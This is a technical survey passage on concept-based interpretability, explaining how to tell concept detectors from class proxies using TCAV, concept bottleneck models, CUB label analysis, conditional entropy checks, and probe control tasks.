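# Telling concept detectors from class proxies in explanations of neural networks

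## What a concept explanation claims and how a category can imitate it

Concept-based explanation uses everyday words to describe the inner workings of neural networks. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into successive layers of numbers, called activations, and computes its answer from them. These numbers have no labels, so a researcher who wants to know what one of them stands for looks for a word that fits, such as "striped" or "curved beak", and offers it as the explanation. But photographs with stripes are very often photographs of zebras, so a number that responds only to zebras will also seem to fit the word "striped".

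An input's class, written Y, is the category it belongs to, such as zebra, horse, or a species of bird. A concept, written C, is a property that an input can have or lack, such as stripes in a photograph. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use "concept" more broadly for any reusable piece of information, so "a dog" also counts. Telling a stripe detector from a zebra recogniser requires the narrower sense, which separates properties from categories.

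A concept explanation attaches the word to a unit, which *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines as any function that gives a single number for each input. The simplest unit is one neuron. Since single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, researchers also study directions, which are weighted sums of many neurons. The output of a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a concept from the activations, is also a unit. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set, and each direction in that set is a unit called a dictionary feature. Once a unit is named after a concept, the number it gives for an input x is a concept score, s(x).

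The zebra example comes from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), whose method is called TCAV. The researcher collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both through a trained image classifier, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations in one layer. The direction perpendicular to the boundary serves as the "striped" direction. For each zebra photograph, the researcher then checks whether shifting the activations slightly in that direction would raise the network's output for "zebra". The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which it would. Only the choice of photographs connects the direction to stripes. If most of the striped things in the collection are zebras, the direction may be a zebra direction, and the later steps will still produce a score.

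A concept bottleneck model has named concepts built in. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) train a network to predict a list of human-chosen concepts from an image, then predict the class from those concept scores alone. For bird photographs, the concepts are attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and for knee x-rays they are clinical signs such as bone spurs. A radiologist can check the score for "bone spur", change it, and see whether the predicted arthritis severity changes.

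### Two wrong names and two hypotheses

If a unit fires on every zebra, even one so caked in mud that no stripe shows, but not on striped shirts, it is a mistake to name it "stripes". It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and name a unit "zebra" because most of its strongest examples in the dataset are zebras, when it also fires on tigers and on striped shirts and sofas. Oikarinen and colleagues sort most naming failures into these two kinds. A name can be too generic, covering inputs that do not activate the unit, or too specific, leaving out inputs that do.

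Sometimes the class name is the correct label for a unit. A classifier's output neuron for "zebra" is supposed to respond to zebras, and Oikarinen and colleagues use such final-layer neurons as test cases because their correct names are known. Following the class is a problem only when the unit is labeled with the name of a concept, which makes it a class proxy. A concept detector is a score that changes when the evidence for its concept changes, whatever the class.

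Symbols make the two hypotheses easier to test. For a pure class proxy,

P(s | C, Y) = P(s | Y).

Once Y is known, the score tells nothing more about C: among zebras, the ones with visible stripes and the ones without get the same spread of scores. A detector calls for a different kind of comparison, in which someone changes the concept and leaves the rest of the image alone. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept on a classifier's output f as

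E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)].

The operator "do" means adding the concept to an image or removing it, rather than selecting images that happen to have it. Replacing f with s in the formula gives the effect of a concept on the score named after it. Adding or removing stripes has a large effect on the score of a stripe detector, whether the image shows a zebra or a sofa, but no effect on the score of a pure class proxy.

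There are two catches. If every zebra in the data has stripes and no horse does, then Y fixes C, and the equation for a pure proxy holds trivially for any score whatever, a perfect stripe detector included. Data of that kind cannot decide between the hypotheses, however much of it there is. The other catch is that stripes are themselves a cue to zebras. A real zebra recogniser works from the look of the animal, so its score may well fall when someone paints out the stripes. This is why the definition of a detector needs the words "whatever the class", and why it helps to put stripes on something that is not a zebra as well as to take them off something that is. Idealised scores show the pattern, with a third unit added that goes by the name "striped" but in fact reads the zebra's bristly mane:

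| Photograph | Stripe detector | Pure zebra proxy | Mane reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra, whole animal | high | high | high |
| Zebra, stripes painted out | low | high | high |
| Zebra, mane out of frame | high | high | low |
| Horse, stripes painted on | high | low | low |

The mane reader is neither pure type. It responds to a visible, local feature, but the wrong one, and the equation alone may not distinguish it from a zebra proxy, since a missing mane need not be connected with missing stripes. Such cases are common in practice. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, built a bird model in which each concept score depends on one small patch of the image, and found that scores for body, wing and tail concepts were mostly based on patches of the head. The head is a good indicator of the species, and in training all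 birds of a species had the same concept labels. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, erased the bill from a photograph of a bird and still got confident predictions about the bill's colour, length and shape. Two of these predictions persisted when the whole head was removed. This single edited photograph shows that a score does not have to depend on the part it is named for, but not how often this happens.

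### Where the confusion comes from

The most obvious way a category can imitate a concept is by co-occurring with it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show zebras, and stripes are visible in 98 of those and in 18 of the other 900. A unit that recognises zebras perfectly but has no sensitivity to stripes would still be right about stripes in 980 of the 1,000 photographs. A network can learn such a shortcut during training. Heidemann and colleagues trained a network on generated images of simple solids in which two shapes, a torus and an icosphere, always appeared together or not at all, then tested it on images where the shapes varied independently. It got the torus right 99.5% of the time and the icosphere 43.1%, which is consistent with the network having learned one shape and used it for both labels. With their full training set, performance began to suffer only at correlations of about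 0.9, so a modest number of exceptions can be enough for a network to distinguish two concepts.

A class may also be easier to learn than the concepts used to explain it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained linear classifiers on the features of a standard image network and compared how well they learned concepts with how well a scene classifier learned its classes. One explanation of the class "bathroom" used the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. This makes it doubtful that the network first detects a bathtub and then infers a bathroom from it.

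Co-occurrence between a concept and a class can mislead an investigator even when the network does not use the concept. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, with 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical ones green. Given enough training data, the network did not use colour, since its output stayed the same when they flipped only the colour of a bar. TCAV nevertheless gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest possible.

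A unit's name also depends on the dataset used to choose it. Researchers commonly run the network on a collection of images with concept labels, note which images or image regions activate a unit, and name the unit after the concept whose labels match best. Ramaswamy and colleagues did this for the same unchanged scene classifier with two collections, ADE20k and Pascal, and 60 of 123 neurons received very different names. One neuron was named "runway" with ADE20k and "airplane" with Pascal, two things that often appear in the same photograph, but another was named "pool-table" and "horse". The researchers suspect that the names differ because of the make-up of the collections. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12.0% of Pascal and 0.5% of ADE20k. Similarly, if the only striped things in a collection are zebras, "striped" and "zebra" will match any unit equally well.

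Even with ideal photographs, nested labels would make it easy to misname a neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that fires only on the dogs and the cat. Its right name is "pet". But scoring names by the share of activating pictures they cover gives "animal" a perfect score too. Scoring them by the share of their pictures that activate the neuron gives "dog" and "cat" perfect scores as well. To account for both kinds of error, one can divide the number of pictures that both fit the name and activate the neuron by the number that do either. This gives "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33. "Zebra", "striped animal" and "striped" nest in nearly the same way, and a person who looks only at the pictures that most strongly activate a zebra unit could accept any of the three.

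### Readable, responded to, used

"The network recognises zebras by their stripes" combines three claims that need different evidence: that an observer can tell from the activations whether stripes are present, that a particular unit responds to stripes, and that the network uses stripes to reach its answer.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction across neuroscience, philosophy and computer science, where "representation" can mean a state that carries information, a state that carries it in a usable form, or a state that the system in fact uses. Whether information is readable depends on what is reading it. The signal that leaves the retina contains the identity of the object in view, but a simple linear decoder cannot extract it, and the brain has to process the signal further first. A state can also hold relevant information in a convenient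 form without having any causal effect on behaviour. Similarly, Barez and colleagues point out that an accurate probe may be detecting leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, or a feature that merely correlates with the property.

Most explanations of units describe which inputs produce a high activation, but not what the activation does afterwards. Oikarinen and colleagues call these explanations input-based. Some philosophers require more before they call something a representation. According to the summary in *Representation in large language models* (2025), Harding's *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing* (2023) requires that the system use the information to perform its task.

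None of the three claims guarantees the others. If a layer encoded only the species, a probe could still report stripes with 98% accuracy in the 1,000 photographs above, even though no unit in the layer responded to stripes. A unit might also respond faithfully to stripes but have no effect on the answer. Evidence that the network uses a unit doesn't show that the unit's name is correct. Suppose someone switches off a zebra unit named "stripes", and the output for "zebra" collapses. We would expect the same result if the unit did detect stripes.

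If a concept is misnamed, correcting its score can change the model's prediction for the wrong reason. Koh and colleagues state that such corrections are valid only to the extent that the predicted concepts match the true ones. They propose estimating this match from the accuracy of the concept scores on held-out data, but warn that a model can score well on a skewed sample by using spurious correlations. Saralajew and colleagues explain how a correction can then fail, though they argue from how these models learn and did not measure corrections themselves. If the score for "curved beak" follows cues to the species elsewhere in the image, the part of the model that predicts the species learns to treat a high value as evidence for certain species. When a person sees a straight beak in the photograph and sets the score to zero, she means only to describe the beak, but the model treats the change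 as evidence against those species. Someone who only inspects the scores can be misled in a similar way, because a high value for "curved beak" may look like a reason for the predicted species when it is the same species judgement under another name.

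## Check how far the class fixes the concept labels

We can tell whether a "curved beak" score reflects the beak or just the species only if the test data include birds of the same species with different beak labels. The first check therefore needs no neural network, only the table that lists each photograph's class and concepts. The dataset that most of this research uses fails this check because the class determines every concept label.

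### How the bird labels came about

Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) introduced CUB-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of bird photographs, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, each photograph labeled with 312 yes-or-no attributes and the locations of 15 body parts (Caltech, 2011). Each photograph was annotated by a single worker from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who also rated the certainty of each answer from 1 ("not observable") to 4 ("definitely"). Of the 123 papers on concept bottleneck models since 2020 that Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Measuring What Matters*, 72 used CUB.

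Most of this work modifies the workers' answers before using them. Koh and colleagues found the answers too noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the attribute "black wings", every crow got it, and otherwise no crow did. They then kept only the 112 attributes that at least ten species had, because rarer ones offer too few positive examples to learn from. The vote turns the workers' instance-level labels, which describe each photograph separately, into class-level labels, which are identical for every photograph of a species.

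Suppose a species has 60 photographs, about the average in CUB, of which 36 show red males and 24 show brown females. The vote labels all 60 photographs red, which is visibly wrong for the 24 females. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) follows the same procedure because it improves overall performance, but warns that it can make a model less fair.

The knee x-rays that Koh and colleagues used alongside the birds do not have this problem. Radiologists graded ten signs on each x-ray, and two knees with the same arthritis grade can differ in any of them.

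### Why these labels cannot decide the question

The conditional entropy H(C | Y) measures how uncertain someone would still be about a concept, on average, after learning the class:

H(C | Y) = − Σ_y P(y) Σ_c P(c | y) log₂ P(c | y)

For the species with 36 red and 24 brown birds, the entropy of "red" is 0.97 bits, close to the 1 bit of a fair coin toss. The vote reduces the entropy to zero for every concept within every species, so H(C | Y) is zero throughout the processed dataset.

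The information that a score s carries about the concept, over and above the class, is

I(s; C | Y) = H(C | Y) − H(C | Y, s).

Entropy is never negative, and conditioning on s as well as Y cannot increase it. So if the first term is zero, the second must be too, and I(s; C | Y) = 0 for every score, whether it comes from a perfect wing detector, a species recogniser or a random number generator.

Accuracy on such data can still expose a score that follows neither the concept nor the class. A score that does well may vary between crows, perhaps because some have their wings hidden, but every crow has the same label, so there is nothing to compare this variation with.

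H(C | Y) can be zero because the concept never varies within a class or because the labels omit the variation, and the two cases need different remedies. Heidemann and colleagues also studied a German traffic sign dataset, for which they defined 43 concepts themselves and assigned them to the 43 types of sign. Every stop sign really is octagonal, so relabelling the photographs would change nothing, and an investigator would need new images, such as a round sign with the word "stop" on it. In CUB, birds of the same species do vary, but the vote removes this variation from the labels. Going back to the instance-level labels recovers some of it, along with the noise that the vote was meant to remove.

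### What a species classifier scores on concepts

Saralajew and colleagues point out that a model that always recognises the species can reach 100% concept accuracy on the processed labels without detecting any of the concepts, because it can look up each species' concepts in a table. Real classifiers make mistakes, so the following illustrative calculation, which is not a published result, estimates how well an imperfect one would do.

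Let the classifier name the right species 75% of the time and copy that species' concept list. Take a concept that a share q of the species have. If the species is right, so is the copied label. If the species is wrong, the label may still be right by luck. Assume that mistakes fall on random species. Then the true species and the wrong one both have the concept with probability q², and both lack it with probability (1 − q)². The expected concept accuracy is

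0.75 + 0.25 × (q² + (1 − q)²),

which for q = 0.2 gives 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.68 = 0.92.

| Share of species with the concept | Always answering "absent" | Species lookup, 75% of species right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.0% | 97.6% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 95.5% |
| 20% | 80.0% | 92.0% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 87.5% |

Rare concepts inflate the lookup's accuracy, and CUB's encoding of attributes makes concepts rarer. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) explains that a single question such as wing colour becomes a row of yes-or-no concepts, one for red, one for brown and so on, most of which are "no" for any given bird. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on birds with the concept and on birds without it, removes the advantage of rarity. Under the same assumption, however, the lookup still gets 87.5% at every value of q, because it is still right in the 75% of cases in which the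 classifier identifies the species correctly.

Assuming that mistakes are random almost certainly underestimates the lookup's concept accuracy. A classifier is more likely to confuse a sparrow with another sparrow than with a pelican, and two sparrows share more concepts than two species drawn at random. Koh and colleagues' best bottleneck model for birds got about 80% of species and 97% of concepts right. A lookup with the same species accuracy would match that concept accuracy if the species it confused shared about 84% of their labels, compared with 68% for random pairs at q = 0.2. Anyone with the classifier's list of mistakes can check whether they do. Without that check, 97% concept accuracy is compatible with a model that detects every concept and with one that detects none.

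On class-level labels, the warning by Koh and colleagues about skewed samples applies to the entire test set.

### How well the labels describe the photographs

Saralajew and colleagues compared class-level labels with workers' answers for the same 112 concepts and found that they agreed on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the answers that workers marked "definitely", about 55% of the total, raised agreement to only 84%, so workers' uncertainty is not the main cause of the disagreement.

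They give three causes. Some concepts are typical of the species but hidden in the photograph by the bird's pose, a branch or low resolution. The vote erases real differences between sexes and plumages. The workers also made mistakes, such as describing the body and tail of a bird when only its head is in the picture. Agreement is lowest for concepts that are hard to see, such as details of the tail, and higher for overall colour and size.

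Hidden parts cannot explain most of the conflicts, because in 64–65% of them the worker marked the concept as present and the class-level label is "absent". Either the bird differs from most of its species or the worker was wrong. Only one worker labeled each photograph, so the data are not enough to tell which.

A model that recognised every species but detected no concepts would score 100% on the class-level labels, while a model that reproduced the workers' answers exactly would score 82%. Training on these labels therefore wrongly rewards a model for inferring concepts from the species. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can score well above 82% only by predicting concepts that are typical of the species but not visible in the image.

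That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because it treats the workers' answers as the truth. We can roughly estimate their error rate from *Describing Objects by their Attributes* (Farhadi, Endres and colleagues, 2009), in which Mechanical Turk workers labeled everyday objects with 64 attributes and agreed with one another 84.1% of the time. If each worker errs independently with probability e, two of them agree with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e), which puts e at about 9%. If the bird workers erred at the same rate, whatever the class-level label, a flawless observer would disagree with the class-level labels on about 11% of pairs, not 18%, and would score 89%. This estimate is rough, since the error rate comes from a different dataset. The argument still holds, because 97% is well above 89% too, but a model that scores 88% on class-level labels may be making no mistakes.

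Scoring models on the other set of labels doesn't settle whether they detect concepts or infer them from the class. A standard bottleneck model that Saralajew and colleagues trained on class-level labels got 94.6% of those labels right but only 81.1% of the workers' answers, almost exactly what a perfect species lookup would get. But the same type of model trained on the workers' answers did no better at predicting them (80.0%) and got 84.1% of the class-level labels right. Saralajew and colleagues take these results to mean that both sets of labels capture the same underlying attributes. That seems fair, with the caveat that labels for rare concepts often agree by chance. Two unrelated sets of labels that each marked a fifth of all pairs as present would agree on 68% of them.

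### How many species the concepts can identify

Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers to name the species in an image from only the workers' 112 answers about it, which indicates how well a bottleneck model could do with the concepts alone. They tried logistic regression, a small neural network and gradient-boosted decision trees. The neural network did best, naming the correct species for 37.5% of the test photographs, compared with 0.5% for guessing. They left out the class-level labels because each species has a unique list of them, which makes the task trivial.

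Papers on bottleneck models commonly report species accuracies above 70%. Accuracy above 37.5% does not by itself show cheating, because Saralajew and colleagues have good reason to call that figure the centre of a reference band, not a ceiling on what honest concept reasoning can achieve. The workers' mistakes lower it. At an error rate of 9%, about ten of the 112 answers for each photograph would be wrong, and better annotators would supply a more useful description. A yes-or-no answer also discards visible detail that belongs to the concept. Two species may both count as having a yellow breast when one is lemon and the other closer to orange, and a score between 0 and 1 can carry some of that difference.

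The amount of training data may also matter. The standard split has 4,796 training photographs, about 24 per species, which is few for learning which combinations of 112 unreliable answers indicate each species. Accuracy fell considerably when Saralajew and colleagues masked all but the most certain answers, so the uncertain answers evidently contain useful information as well as noise.

So a species accuracy of 75% is a reason to look for the source of the extra information, which may be finer visual evidence for the concepts or cues to the species. In a separate check, the same study audits trained models to look for that source.

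### Attributes before concept bottlenecks

Class-level labels suited the problem that first made them popular, which was recognising kinds of animal for which a system had no training images. In *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) describe a system that learns attributes from familiar animals and then identifies an unfamiliar one from a list of its attributes. Because the system has no photographs of the new animal, that list can only describe the whole class. Their dataset, available through ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification*, has 30,475 images of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attribute values for each kind taken from an older table. Its replacement, AwA2, has 37,322 images and, according to ISTA, the same classes and the same sort of table. AwA2 is the second most common dataset in the count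 by Skirzyński and colleagues, with 22 papers, and H(C | Y) is zero there too.

Testing on unseen classes avoids part of the difficulty. A model trained without zebras cannot have learned which attributes go with the zebra class, so getting them right is better evidence of concept detection than getting a familiar animal's attributes right. It is still not conclusive, because the model may treat the zebra as a kind of horse and predict the horse's attributes, which will be right about hooves, tail and four legs. The most informative attributes are those that differ between the new class and the most similar training class.

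In the same year, Farhadi and colleagues illustrated the problem of proxies with a wheel classifier trained on cars, motorbikes, buses and trains. All the wheels in the training data are surrounded by metal, so the classifier may learn to detect metal instead of wheels and then fail on a wooden carriage. Ordinary feature selection does not help, since metal predicts wheels in that data.

To remedy this, they made the comparison within each class. They took only the cars and fitted a logistic regression to separate cars with visible wheels from cars without, using a penalty that sets most feature weights to zero. They did the same for motorbikes, buses and trains, pooled the features with nonzero weights, and trained a single wheel classifier on all classes using only those features. This excludes features that respond to metal, because the cars without visible wheels are metallic too. In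 the notation above, they kept features that carry information about C once Y is fixed.

To test the result, they trained on the a-Pascal image collection, where the labels for "wheel" and "metallic" had a correlation of 0.71, and tested on a-Yahoo, where the correlation was only 0.17. When the two classifiers used all features, their predictions on the new images had a correlation of 0.56, reflecting the correlation in the training data. With the selected features, it was 0.28. The selected features also improved results on tasks that need an attribute classifier to detect what its name says. When the system reported something unusual about an object, such as cloth on a motorbike, it was right 47.3% of the time, up from 24.5%.

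The method has limits. A correlation of 0.28 is still higher than the true 0.17. Comparing within a class also removes only cues to the class, not other properties that vary with the concept inside it. For example, a car without visible wheels is usually seen from an odd angle or behind something, so a feature that separates cars with visible wheels from cars without them may respond to the viewpoint. *Decorrelating Semantic Visual Attributes by Resisting the Urge to Share* (Jayaraman, Sha and Grauman, 2014) described attribute learners as prone to learning correlated properties, and proposed training the attributes jointly to keep them apart.

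The procedure of Farhadi and colleagues cannot be used on the processed CUB labels, because all images of a species have the same label for any given concept. A regression fitted within one species would have nothing to separate.

### What to compute on a new dataset

The first step is to compute the ratio H(C | Y) / H(C) for each concept from the annotators' original labels, before any vote. H(C) is the uncertainty about the concept when the class is unknown. The ratio ranges from 0, when the class fixes the concept, to 1, when the class gives no information about it. In the earlier example of 1,000 photographs, with stripes on 98 of the 100 zebras and in 18 of the 900 other photographs, H(C) is 0.52 bits and H(C | Y) is 0.14 bits, so the ratio is 0.27.

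The number of classes gives a quick idea of how far the class can fix the concepts, because it limits how much information the class label can hold. With 200 equally common species, the label holds 7.6 bits. The synthetic benchmark of Skirzyński and colleagues has 7,680 different cartoon robots of only two types, so the type holds at most one bit, and most of the variation in heads, hands and feet has to occur within a type. A single concept may still coincide with the type, so the ratio has to be calculated for each concept.

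The next step is to count the exceptions, the inputs whose concept label differs from the majority in their class, because an average can hide how little evidence there is. The striped example has 20 exceptions, two plain zebras and 18 striped things that are not zebras, and only these photographs help tell a stripe detector from a zebra recogniser. The number of classes they come from also matters. If all 18 striped exceptions are tigers, a unit that responds to zebras and tigers will look like a stripe detector.

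Labelling errors also collect among the exceptions. If annotators mislabel 1% of the 1,000 photographs, they add about ten false exceptions to the 20 real ones. On the rough figures for CUB above, more than two-fifths of the exceptions would be workers' mistakes. Paying a second person to check the exceptions is worthwhile even if there is no money to check anything else. That person should record "not visible" separately from "absent", because a black wing hidden by a branch is not evidence about a bird with white wings.

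Correlations between concepts need the same check, because one concept can stand in for another just as a class can. Among the 5,095 pairs of CUB concepts that Heidemann and colleagues compared, 119 had a correlation of 0.6 or more, and the highest was between a blue forehead and a blue crown. For strongly correlated pairs, the model was less accurate on test images with only one of the two concepts than on those where both had the same value. This comparison requires enough images of each kind, and only 18 of the 903 traffic-sign pairs had them. If no image shows one concept without the other, the pair should count as a single concept.

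The final step is to run the lookup baseline itself instead of relying on the formula. This means training an ordinary classifier for the class, replacing each prediction with the predicted class's majority concept list, and scoring the result with the metric the concept model will have to meet. The score then accounts for the classifier's real confusions. It also helps to score both the lookup and the concept model on the exceptions alone. Whenever the lookup gets the class right, it gets every exception wrong, so a concept model that does well on exceptions whose labels a second person has checked is using information other than the class.

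## Compare a probe with controls that know only the class

To train a linear probe, a researcher freezes the network, runs labeled photographs through it and stores the activations of one layer. Each photograph x becomes a list of d numbers, h(x). Logistic regression then finds d weights w and an offset b such that the concept score

s(x) = w · h(x) + b

is positive for photographs with the concept and negative for those without. The usual result is the share of new photographs for which the sign of the score is right.

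Suppose a probe for "black wings" classifies 96% of new bird photographs correctly. The probe may be using information about wing colour in the layer, or the layer may hold only the species and the probe may have sorted the species into two groups. If the layer separates the species well, a linear probe can learn any grouping of them, so accuracy cannot rule out the second explanation.

### Why any grouping of the classes will do

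Take K classes and let μ_k be the average activation of class k. Choose any grouping of the classes and write it as targets t_k, which are +1 for classes in the group and −1 for the rest. A probe that hits every target at the class means must satisfy

w · μ_k + b = t_k for k = 1, …, K.

These are K linear equations in d + 1 unknowns. They have a solution for every grouping if the means are affinely independent, that is, if none of them is a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to one. Three points are affinely independent unless they lie on one line, and four unless they lie in one plane. K affinely independent points need at least K − 1 dimensions. If the means are not affinely independent, at least one grouping can't be separated by a flat boundary, because some weighted average of the means in one group equals a weighted average of the means in the other, and the same point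 can't be on both sides.

Real photographs are not exactly at their class means. If a photograph of class k differs from its class mean by e, its score is t_k + w · e, which still has the right sign as long as w · e is between −1 and 1. The photographs therefore need to be close to their class means only in the direction of w.

For 200 bird species and a layer of 2,048 numbers, a common size in image networks, the class means span at most 199 dimensions. There are 2^200 ways, or about 10^60, to divide the species into two groups. If the means are affinely independent, a linear probe can separate them for every one of these divisions. One such probe sorts the species by whether they have black wings, and another by whether their English names have an even number of letters.

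With class-level labels, CUB's 11,788 photographs supply only 200 separate facts about black wings, one per species, and the probe has 2,049 adjustable parameters to fit them. Another hundred photographs of crows help the probe recognise crows but add no information about which birds have black wings. Testing on new photographs of the same species doesn't add any either. The effective sample size is the number of classes, or less if related species have the same wings.

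### When trained networks come close to this condition

Networks trained to classify images tend towards the arrangement that makes every grouping of classes learnable. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) measured the last layer of three kinds of image network on seven datasets, continuing training long after the networks had almost stopped making mistakes on the training images. The activations of each class shrank towards the class mean, and the class means moved towards the corners of a simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a regular tetrahedron, with equal distances from their common centre and equal angles to one another. The K corners of a simplex are affinely independent and span exactly K − 1 dimensions, so this "neural collapse" meets both halves of the condition. *Heads collapse, features stay*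 (2025) describes the arrangement as provably optimal for standard supervised objectives, so it is not an accident of a few training runs.

The simplex also lets us calculate how close a photograph must be to its class mean for the probe to classify it correctly. Let R be the distance of each class mean from the common centre. For a grouping that divides the classes evenly, the smallest weights that hit all the targets have length √(K − 1)/R, so a photograph can be up to R/√(K − 1) from its class mean in the direction of w. For 200 species this limit is 0.07R. But a deviation in a random direction in 2,048 dimensions typically has a component of about 1/45 of its length along any given line. Even a photograph as far from its class mean as the class mean is from the centre would usually move by about 0.02R in the direction of w, well within the limit. Real deviations are not random, though.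 Blurring a photograph of a crow moves it towards the raven class mean, so a probe's mistakes will be concentrated among similar species.

Full collapse would also rule out finding a concept detector in that layer. If every zebra produces the same activations, no probe can tell a zebra with visible stripes from one covered in mud, so a "striped" probe can only be a class proxy.

Papyan and colleagues measured the last layer on training images, and activations may vary more within each class for new images or in earlier layers. For text, *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) says the conditions for neural collapse include that near-identical inputs belong to the same class and that training continues past zero error. A model that predicts the next word cannot meet the first condition, because the same opening words have many possible continuations. Researchers therefore need to measure whether a particular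 layer allows arbitrary groupings.

### Random labels as a measuring instrument

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with the same tag frequencies as in the real data, and used that tag for every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence. A probe can solve this task only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

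| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real task, but they differ greatly in how well they can memorise. Dropout, a popular method that restrains a network by switching off random units during training, did not reliably help. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the linear probe was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), so word identity may simply be easier to read from the first.

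The probe's 71.2% accuracy on random tags shows that it could have memorised real tags too. We can't infer from that figure how many of the 97.2 points came from memorising, because real tags follow patterns that random tags lack. Selectivity therefore doesn't separate the memorised part of a probe's accuracy from the rest.

The method remains in use. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (Starace, Papakostas and colleagues, 2023) reported 96% on parts of speech and 63% on the control task. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) subtracts a control-task result from the real-task result to track how a model learns concepts during training. Barez and colleagues recommend control-task baselines as a standard for all probing studies.

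For images, the species takes the place of the word type. If a fifth of the species have black wings, the researcher picks a fifth of the species at random, labels every photograph of them "present", and trains a probe with the same settings on the same photographs. She repeats this with, say, 100 random attributes and checks where the real concept's score ranks among theirs. If the probe gets 96% for black wings and 95% for a typical random attribute, the 96% is no evidence about wings.

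But a probe can score higher on a real concept than on random attributes without detecting the concept. A probe that works like the earlier species lookup, with 80% of species right and 84% of labels shared between the species it confuses, gets 96.8% on real concepts. It gets 93.6% on a random attribute present in a fifth of the species, because two species agree on that attribute only 68% of the time. The selectivity of 3.2 points comes entirely from the resemblance between confused species, such as two sparrows, which share real concepts more often than random attributes. A fairer control would assign the random attributes so that similar species share them as often as they share the real concept.

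Some controls look similar but are much weaker. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, shuffles the correct labels among the images, and probes for dog breeds then score between 4.7% and 6.1%. Even a probe that recognises categories perfectly would score this poorly, because no probe can predict shuffled labels for new images. This control is acceptable when the probe is meant to recognise the category, but a control for a concept probe has to give every image of a class the same random label.

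### Is memorising a fault?

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues objected to the reasoning behind control tasks. They argue that probing estimates how much information a representation carries about a property. Every probe gives a lower bound on that information, and the best probe gives the tightest one, so it makes no sense to prefer a weaker probe because it memorises badly. They add that memorising is part of knowing a language, since people have to learn words one by one. They also find the control task unlike language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, and the ideal solution is a lookup table with no trained parameters.

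They acknowledge that, by their argument, if a model gives every sentence a different representation, the representation contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence did. Perfect probes would therefore reveal facts about language but none about the model. Representations can still differ in how easily a probe can extract the information, but their paper leaves it to others to define that ease.

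They did agree that probes need a baseline, and proposed one of their own. Let c be a function that reduces a representation R to something simpler, such as the identity of the word. The gain is the information about the property T that the full representation adds:

I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = I(T; R | c(R)).

One study compared multilingual BERT, whose representation of a word depends on its sentence, with fastText, which gives each word the same representation everywhere. BERT's estimated gain in information about parts of speech was positive in only five of the eleven languages tested, and in English it was 0.16 bits out of 3.61. Most of what a part-of-speech probe finds is therefore available from the word alone.

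The same baseline works for photographs if c reduces the activations to the class. When the activations identify the class, the gain becomes I(C; h | Y), the information they carry about the concept beyond what the class provides. With class-level labels, this is zero for every layer of every network, for the reason given in the previous section. For such data, the inventors and the critics of control tasks therefore both advise against crediting a layer with a concept that the class already supplies.

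*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) found that accuracy on the control task depends on the network underneath, so it doesn't measure only the probe's own ability to memorise. The paper compared GPT-2, a language model, with a copy that had random weights. With random weights, control accuracy fell from 48.75% to 35.76% for a linear probe, from 69.58% to 45.71% for a probe with a hidden layer, and from 74.48% to 7.66% for the paper's own method, which tunes a prompt so that GPT-2 itself gives the tag. That method had the lowest selectivity of the three on the trained network, even though it learned the least from the random one.

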